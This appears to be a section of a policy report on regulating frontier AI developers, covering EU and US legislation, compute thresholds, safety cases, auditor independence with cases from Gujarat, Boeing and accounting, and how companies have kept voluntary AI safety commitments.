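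Schuett and colleagues expressly set aside how binding a requirement should be. Technical complexity is therefore an argument against detailed rules more than an argument against law. A legislature that can't describe a good test for dangerous capabilities can still make it illegal to skip testing or lie about the results.

Complexity does count against law indirectly, because a vague duty is only as effective as the regulator's ability to tell good compliance from bad. If nobody in government can do that, the duty may achieve little more than a pledge would, while costing more in legal fees. For this reason Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments enact broad principles, have regulators and outside experts supervise companies closely, and urgently hire the staff to do it. California has enacted something like broad principles, but its statute doesn't make any official responsible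 for deciding whether a company's safety framework is good enough.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

A detailed AI law can quickly go out of date, as the EU found while drafting its own. Mueller and Yoo (2025) recount in *Taking Standards Seriously* that European regulators spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a particular use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models.

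The final AI Act states the duties for these models briefly. Providers of the most advanced ones must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter commits a company to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to send the Commission a report on each model it covers. It sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents but leaves companies much more freedom over how to test a model. This division is close to the one Schuett and colleagues recommend.

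A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, which gives it an agreed way to satisfy a broad duty, while a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that another method is adequate. Signing doesn't give immunity. European technical standards will eventually offer stronger protection because, as Schuett and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the legislation behind it.

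By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. Meta must still comply with the Act, so by refusing it lost only the easier way to show that it does.

Experts can revise the code without asking legislators to amend the Act, which is a clear advantage over putting everything in the Act itself. But the Commission still has to decide whether a company's tests were good enough. It has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how demanding it will be.

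### Compute thresholds

Legislatures have been far more precise about which models their laws cover. California sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Developers can estimate in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (another name for the weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 1 trillion parameters:

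- 16 trillion tokens need 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold.
- 17 trillion tokens need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above it.

The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but only one would count as a frontier model. Any numerical line has this problem. It matters more if training compute is also a poor guide to danger, as Mueller and Yoo argue. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training compute. Several commentators said this would have made California's earlier bill, SB 1047, obsolete before it took effect, because that bill also used a threshold of 10^26. Other analysts disputed the widely reported estimates of DeepSeek's costs. Even so, developers can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation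 while it answers, which a training compute threshold doesn't count.

A compute threshold is still a sensible first filter. A huge number of companies train AI models, and nearly all of those models are harmless. Principles take the most work to apply when there are many cases to judge, as there would be if a regulator had to assess the danger of every model. Checking whether a model's training compute exceeds a threshold takes almost no effort.

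Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model's developer may have no duties at all, while the harmless model's developer only does some unnecessary paperwork. The EU reduces both kinds of error by combining the rule with a principle. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, although Mueller and Yoo point out that even this takes a formal process.

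### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave the detail to private standards bodies, whose standards companies would adopt voluntarily. They argue that every real arrangement has defects, including this one, so people should compare private standards with existing regulators rather than ideal ones.

They agree with many supporters of regulation that broad principles are too vague to guide an engineer. Somebody has to turn "robust" or "fair" into a test that a system can pass or fail, and governments have often done this badly. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt communications but still let law enforcement read them. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. People can ignore a bad voluntary standard, but if the chip had been compulsory, they would have been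 stuck with its flaws until the government changed its mind.

Voluntary standards can also compete with each other. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too, because people can leave them, which they can't do with a national regulator. When Tim Berners-Lee and other developers of early web browsers grew frustrated with how slow the Internet Engineering Task Force was, they left and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

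The people who build AI systems also usually learn about new problems before officials do. Governments can hire experts, but Mueller and Yoo note that private salaries for people with new AI doctorates can reach $800,000. One team of generalists may not be enough, since a medical diagnosis system and a driverless car need different tests. A private standard can also apply in many countries at once without a treaty between their governments.

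Mueller and Yoo also object to principle-based law because, if the government threatens penalties without saying what compliance means, large companies can hire specialists to work it out and small ones can't. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty because they are few and rich. Mueller and Yoo are discussing AI companies of every size, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their objection is a good reason to exempt a ten-person company from vague duties, but it is much weaker for Google.

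Government would still have a role in their proposal. Courts would hear negligence claims, and following a recognised standard could help a company show that it took reasonable care. Regulators would punish companies that lied about which standards they followed. Most importantly, governments would keep a credible threat to legislate if companies adopted weak standards or none, so the case for private standards depends partly on governments being ready to pass a law.

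### Objections to private standards

Wi-Fi spread because companies gained from adopting it. A laptop maker that ignored the standard would have sold laptops that couldn't connect to anyone's network. Most buyers of an AI model, by contrast, wouldn't notice if its developer had ignored a standard for biological weapons testing. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may not volunteer for standards that cost money and bring no immediate benefit, and they rely on bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of legislation to fill the gap. Those pressures are real but much less reliable than customer demand.

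Private standards can also be slow. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, and the more people they include, the longer agreement takes. The European bodies writing standards for the AI Act have already missed their deadline. A body can move faster by switching to majority votes or shortening the comment period, but then the people it outvotes or leaves out have less reason to accept the result.

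Setting standards too early is also risky. In the 1980s ISO planned a set of computer network standards in advance, with the support of many governments. They lost to the simpler protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which required working versions before it approved anything. Mueller and Yoo conclude that a premature safety standard may give only an illusion of safety. This weakens their own argument when it is applied to frontier models. If nobody yet knows what a thorough evaluation looks like, having a private committee set the standard instead of a regulator won't supply that knowledge.

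Industry can also dominate the committees. Large companies can employ people to work on standards full time, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants. Even if most of them object, the body could declare consensus as long as virtually everyone else is in favour and it has genuinely tried to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. Reading the standards can also be expensive, since ISO's main standard on AI management costs 199 Swiss francs.

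Mueller and Yoo reply that companies influence regulators too, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes regulators are neutral. But an industry that dominates a committee can write the standard itself, without needing an official to agree as it would when lobbying a regulator.

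Finally, a detailed standard encourages box-ticking whether a government or a private body writes it. A company can complete every step on a list and still release a dangerous model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Using one avoids both prescribing the safety steps and simply trusting the company. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer looks for weaknesses, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it. The system counts as unsafe until they do.

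Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch what each might contain for a current model:

- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million a year.
- **Argument:** the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if somebody tries to use it that way.
- **Evidence:** test results, a report from outside red-teamers, and experts' views on which capabilities would be dangerous.
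- **Scope:** the case covers this model with these safeguards, and the developer must write a new one after substantial further training.

Testing alone could never establish that objective, because it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below one in 10 million. The reader has to be persuaded by the reasoning that connects the tests to the conclusion. A good reviewer can challenge each step of that reasoning but would find much less to challenge in a checklist.

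A law could combine a rule with a principle by requiring developers to make a safety case before every release and to keep the risk acceptable, while leaving the method to them. Schuett and colleagues suggest such a requirement because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

Safety cases grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following specific design rules, and critics said this gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

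Critics say safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and a bad one is hard to detect. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly believe in them, but people who have spent years writing safety cases may not be the best judges.

The problem is likely to get worse as AI improves. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but only if the model is in fact that weak, and for cyberattacks this is already hard to argue about a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Without that argument, the developer would have to show that the model's safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more capable systems.

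Judging a safety case may also be harder than Schuett and colleagues assume. A reviewer has to know whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, and by their own account the developer's staff know most about how to do that. A government that wants to require safety cases therefore needs to hire people, before the first case arrives, who can run such tests themselves. Otherwise its officials will have no good grounds for rejecting a long, well-organised document.

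## Judging independence: who writes, checks, pays for and enforces the standard

A reviewer who knows how to test a model may still accept a weak safety case if rejecting it would mean losing a job, a contract or a good relationship with the developer. There are several kinds of independence, but laws often require an "independent" auditor without distinguishing between them. For example, an auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still be reluctant to criticise it if the developer is its biggest client.

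### Six questions

A government can judge independence by asking who holds each of six roles. Each "yes" in this table marks a role the company controls.

| Role | Short test |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Could the company make the standard easier to meet without anyone else's agreement? |
| Choosing the checker | Could the company replace the checker after an unwelcome finding? |
| Paying | Could the company make the checker poorer, this year or later, for an unwelcome finding? |
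| Receiving the report | Could the company keep a serious finding from the regulator? |
| Publishing | Could the company keep a serious finding from the public? |
| Stopping a release | If the checker found a serious danger the day before launch, could the company launch anyway? |

A company that controls one role can weaken the others. Many laws forbid auditors to accept a fee that depends on the result, but this achieves little if the company decides whom to hire next year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report makes losing the contract 40 percentage points more likely, it costs the auditor an expected 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million, even though this year's fee is fixed. If a false report has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty would have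 to exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable. If somebody else picked the auditor each year, the auditor would no longer have this $2 million incentive to lie, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

Most auditors also care about their reputations and about being right, so this calculation probably exaggerates the problem. An experiment in India measured how large the problem can be in practice.

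### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They took 473 factories and selected about half at random for the new system, which made four changes:

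- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

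The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. That reduction is modest relative to the differences between factories, but the researchers had not changed the pollution limits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

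The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory once it knew how much it was polluting. A regulator without that power might get honest reports but no reduction in pollution.

Back-checks would be harder for AI. An engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney again and compare the readings, but the result of a dangerous-capability test depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the capability. Two honest teams could get different results, which gives a lenient auditor an excuse for a favorable report. Because a false report about an AI model is harder to expose, removing the auditor's incentive to write one probably matters more than it did in Gujarat.

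### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing can't certify its own planes, as Sanger says, but its employees do much of the checking that leads to a certificate. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authorises manufacturers' staff to examine designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected, managed and paid the employees who did this work, and the FAA wrote the standards and could refuse the certificate.

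Two 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this test but did not tell the FAA.

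The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39 per cent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and the committee also criticised FAA managers who overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Still, the FAA's power to refuse a certificate was of little use when it lacked the information to justify a refusal.

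Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each person a manufacturer selects for delegated work and assign them FAA advisers. The Act also penalises supervisors who interfere with the people doing this work. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed. The reform gave the FAA more control over who did the checking, but Boeing still employed and paid them.

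Congress had practical reasons to keep delegation. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Boeing also had much of the expertise.

### Accounting firms after Enron

Large American accounting firms used to review each other. Every few years one firm would examine another's procedures and write a report, an arrangement that the profession ran itself. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review within weeks of the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts Andersen had approved. A firm that reviews a rival this year may have to face a rival's review later, which is a reason to be gentle. (The American nuclear industry also uses peer review, alongside a public regulator.)

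The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with inspection by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can discipline them.

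Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although independent directors now have to do the hiring. Congress left the conflict of interest largely in place and added a public inspector to oversee the auditors. A government that can't take over the hiring of AI auditors could likewise leave it to the companies and have a public inspector oversee the auditors.

There is fairly good evidence that PCAOB inspections improved audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States, some with auditors in countries that refused to admit PCAOB inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly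 to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not seem to treat the PCAOB's inspection reports as a useful signal of an audit firm's quality. One likely reason is that the Act keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This gives firms an incentive to improve, but it also keeps clients from identifying and avoiding a bad auditor in the meantime.

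### Illinois and California

The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describes each deviation and recommends improvements.

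The Act gives some protection against the most obvious conflicts of interest. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs. But the temptation in the earlier calculation remains, because the developer picks the auditor and can pick another next year.

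The developer also receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. State officials may hold unredacted reports too, since the Illinois General Assembly's text exempts any such copies from public records requests. The 30-day limit makes it hard to withhold a bad report, though a developer that saw a draft could still argue for gentler wording. A developer that fails to have an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

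A bigger weakness is that developers write their own safety frameworks, as in California. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that permits dangerous releases.

California instead regulated auditors before requiring audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher tier of "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which a state agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, calls the law a voluntary framework. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

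AB 1405's independence rules forbid auditors to evaluate systems they helped to design or run (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors also can't assign to an audit anyone who worked on its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer can start negotiating the day after finishing.

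An auditor under AB 1405 must report any part of the audit's scope it didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. The report would therefore record a company's refusal to show its test results, but the auditor delivers it to the company. IVOs report to the state each year, though on their own methods, governance and funding rather than on what they found at particular companies.

The table applies the six questions to these laws and to voluntary embedding, in which a company lets outside evaluators work inside it.

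| Role | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Company writes its framework; statute lists the subjects | Company writes its framework; the state sets criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | Company and evaluator agree it |
| Choosing the checker | Company | Company, which may choose nobody | Company |
| Paying | Company | Company | Whoever the agreement names |
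| Receiving the report | Company first, then the state | Company | Whoever the agreement names |
| Publishing | Company, which must publish a redacted copy | Company | Whoever the agreement names |
| Stopping a release | Company, which may face penalties for breaking the law | Company | Company |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a draft of SB 813 under which a private body could certify a model and the developer would then have had immunity from civil claims for harm the model caused. That would have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so developers gain less from a good report and have less reason to shop for one. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators had already removed compulsory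 independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents.

### Proposals that would take roles away from the company

Newsom has since moved towards stronger oversight. His order of 18 September 2026 brought forward the deadlines in both laws, so the state must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and set up the register by December 2027 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). He also asked experts to consider making frontier developers host an IVO in their labs (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*).

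Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can see how staff run tests as well as the results staff choose to send. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see problems as the staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full time at nuclear plants and limits how long each can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way.

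The experts' recommendations, published in November, go much further than either Californian law, and the legislature has enacted none of them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors, and that the experts want it to consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies hire the auditor. State assignment is the closest of these ideas to the Gujarat experiment.

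CalMatters also quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to its next model. Paying auditors from a public fund wouldn't remove that dependence unless they also had a legal right to examine the models.

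Proposals in Congress differ widely on who would check AI systems. Under the VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, a federal agency would write voluntary guidelines for internal and outside checks, but companies would still decide whether to have them done. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, and would forbid them to deploy a model if they refused. Developers therefore couldn't choose a more lenient tester.

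Illinois has also tried to protect its audits from a weaker federal scheme. A developer may comply with a designated federal law instead of parts of the Illinois Act, but only if that law includes independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could still displace the state law altogether.

### Expertise and access

Critics of independent checks argue that outsiders know much less about a model than the staff who built it. An outsider might run a standard test, see nothing alarming and give the public false confidence. These critics would therefore prefer a well-informed employee to an outsider, even if the employee has some conflict of interest.

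Another experiment in Gujarat gives this argument some support. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled the inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been good at guessing which factories were the worst, and the random visits found far fewer extreme violators than the ones inspectors chose. It can therefore make sense to assign auditors at random but let them use their judgment about where to look.

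Access affects how much an outside auditor can learn. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems. An auditor with access to the weights can attack the model more effectively or train it further to see what it can do, and development records show what the company already knew. Developers reasonably worry that outsiders could leak the weights. Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces that risk, which is a good argument for embedding them.

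A government can also use the developer's expertise without relying on its conclusions. The developer could run all the tests and hand over every result, and an outside team chosen by the government could repeat a random sample. The developer would need to preserve the exact model version and settings it used. It should also have a legal duty to disclose alarming results without being asked, because a regulator may not know that a test took place, as happened to the FAA with a simulator test.

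### Capture and political control

A public regulator isn't automatically independent either. Companies lobby regulators, as Mueller and Yoo point out, and regulators' staff may want jobs in the industry. The PCAOB had problems with staff moving to industry despite its protected funding. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors would examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over its use of the leaks and over cheating in internal training exams. Banning staff from taking industry jobs for a year or two after they leave makes this kind of abuse harder, but it can also discourage experts from joining the regulator.

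Politicians can also misuse a regulator. An official with the power to stop a release could block a company that had offended the president, or let a friendly company launch a dangerous model. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, a few months after a change of president, so even a board at some distance from government can lose its chair for political reasons. California's proposed shutdown power would raise the same worry. CalMatters notes that Newsom, who presented it, is widely expected to run for president.

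A company that decides whether to stop its own release isn't neutral, since it earns money from launching. It would be better to divide the power. One body could test the model and publish its main findings, another could decide on the release and give written reasons, and a court could review the decision quickly. Officials would then find it harder to ignore a bad result or invent one. This process would be slower, so an emergency order to stop a release would need to take effect immediately and be reviewed within days.

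Publishing audit reports also helps when an enforcer does nothing. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties over audits and frameworks, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. If an attorney general decided not to act, voters and other states could still see from the redacted reports what that official was ignoring.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Industry objections in Illinois and California were about standards as well as people. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the state would make private firms reach highly subjective judgments about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, argued that California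 was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. But OpenAI supported the two California laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

TechNet has a point, because an auditor without an agreed standard has to invent one, and then a private firm is making policy. Illinois reduces this problem by having auditors check compliance with the Act and with the developer's own framework. This makes the audit more objective, but it lets the company decide what its framework promises. The state could set a minimum for what frameworks contain, as the Californian experts recommend, and have auditors judge compliance with that. The minimum could begin with disclosure and security, which are easier to specify than tests for dangerous capabilities.

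The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said that nothing he saw in an early version of the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who could do the work. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told colleagues that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits.

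He may be right about checks on paperwork and internal controls, which accounting firms already do. Far fewer people can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was thorough, and many of them work for developers or used to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink that pool further. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the bill's specific ones. That may bring in more firms, but not more people who understand dangerous capabilities.

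Accounting also shows that losing auditors isn't always bad. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms, and that these firms were generally of lower quality than those that stayed. This is only partly reassuring for frontier AI, which lacks the thousands of trained people that accounting still had.

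There are few frontier developers, so a state doesn't need hundreds of audit teams. It could begin with the largest developers and the most dangerous capabilities, and share auditors with other states. A public body could assign auditors at random even from a pool of four or five firms. The assignments would be easier to predict than in Gujarat, but no developer could dismiss a firm for an honest report.

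Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. It could collect auditors' fees the same way and pay the auditors itself, which would require new legislation but no new knowledge about AI.

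## Checking how existing voluntary AI commitments have held

Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, Americans depend heavily on what frontier developers have promised to do. The companies made their first large joint promise to a government in July 2023, so a government that is thinking of relying on another one can check how the earlier ones turned out. Four questions help with this:

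- **Is the promise specific?** If nobody can describe what breaking it would look like, nobody can catch a company doing so.
- **Can outsiders see whether the company keeps it?** Otherwise they have only the company's word.
- **Did the company keep it when that became costly?** Most companies will keep a promise to do what they were going to do anyway.
- **What followed a breach?** If nothing did, other companies will have noticed.

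The carmakers' pledge on automatic braking does well on the first two questions. The AI pledges have mostly been harder to check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated material, report publicly on their models, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

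In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

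| Joined | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

(The paper's text gives 37 per cent for both Palantir and Scale AI, but its indicator-by-indicator results add up to 47 and 40, which also fit the group averages.)

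The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. Even OpenAI, the highest scorer, had public evidence for only 25 of the 30 indicators.

The first companies to sign were not necessarily the most committed, because the groups differ in other ways. Six of the seven July 2023 signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and the seventh, Inflection, scored below the average of the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Apple had about five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15.

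The scores also varied a lot between promises. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is close to advertising, but only five published safety evaluations. The best average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned those points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. Red-teaming averaged 35 per cent. Weight security came last at 23 per cent in the detailed results. (The abstract says 17, which is the average if Palantir scored zero instead of full marks.)

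The security score needs the most caution. A company may guard its weights very well but publish nothing about it, since describing its defences could help a thief, and the study would give that company zero. Public documents supported 11 of the 48 possible points for security (three indicators for each of 16 companies), or 23 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 23 to 100 per cent, because companies may be keeping promises they published nothing about. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company did publish something, so the need for secrecy probably isn't the only reason the others didn't.

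The same limit applies to the overall average. Only one of the eight commitments asked companies to publish anything, so companies may have met more than the 53 per cent of indicators for which they had published evidence. The true share could also be lower in places, because Wang and colleagues accepted the companies' own documents as evidence and gave credit for good steps even where other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

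Many of the promises were vague, which better scoring would not have fixed. It is unclear, for example, how much a company must do to "protect children". The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement gave no details on how they should make that decision. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it without having to do anything until it overtook them. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

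The study provides little evidence about whether companies kept their promises when doing so was against their interests, because there was no way to compare their conduct with what they would have done without signing. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. A company with a low score suffered some embarrassment, but this came two years after it had received good publicity for signing.

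### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories, including Nvidia, which was not among the original 16. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

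Setting a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks was a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check online whether a company met it. Several companies published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have had some effect.

The commitments are much looser about what companies must do once they have a framework. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines one that asks companies to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that did no assessment during training could say that none was appropriate. In the most demanding commitment, companies agree not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves.

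The Seoul commitments also allow a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. A signatory that gives its reasons can therefore drop an important safeguard and still comply. Some flexibility is sensible when the science is changing, but it makes a breach very hard to identify.

The Seoul text set no penalties. The Paris summit gave governments an opportunity to compare the frameworks and embarrass any company whose framework was weak or missing. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the rhetoric there emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. The practice of having a framework lasted longer in California, which later made it compulsory.

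### The companies' own safety policies

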